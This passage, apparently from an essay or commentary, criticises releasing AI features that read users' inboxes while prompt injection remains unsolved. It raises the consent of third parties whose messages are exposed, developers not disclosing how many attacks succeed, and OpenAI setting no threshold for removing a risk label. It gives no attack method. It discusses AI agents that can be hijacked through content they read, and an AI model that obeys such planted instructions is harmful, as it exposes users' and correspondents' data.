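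This reply answers a demand for zero risk, which few critics make. It is a weaker answer to concerns about consent, because a user can accept a risk to his own money, but the colleagues and customers whose messages are in his inbox have not agreed to anything. The user also can't weigh the risk properly while developers don't disclose the number of successful attacks. OpenAI promises to remove the label from a feature once security has improved enough for general use, but its announcement sets no threshold.

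The belief that prompt injection is unsolvable is not in itself a reason to release a product. David C largely agrees with OpenAI about the prospects for a complete fix, and concludes that developers should keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
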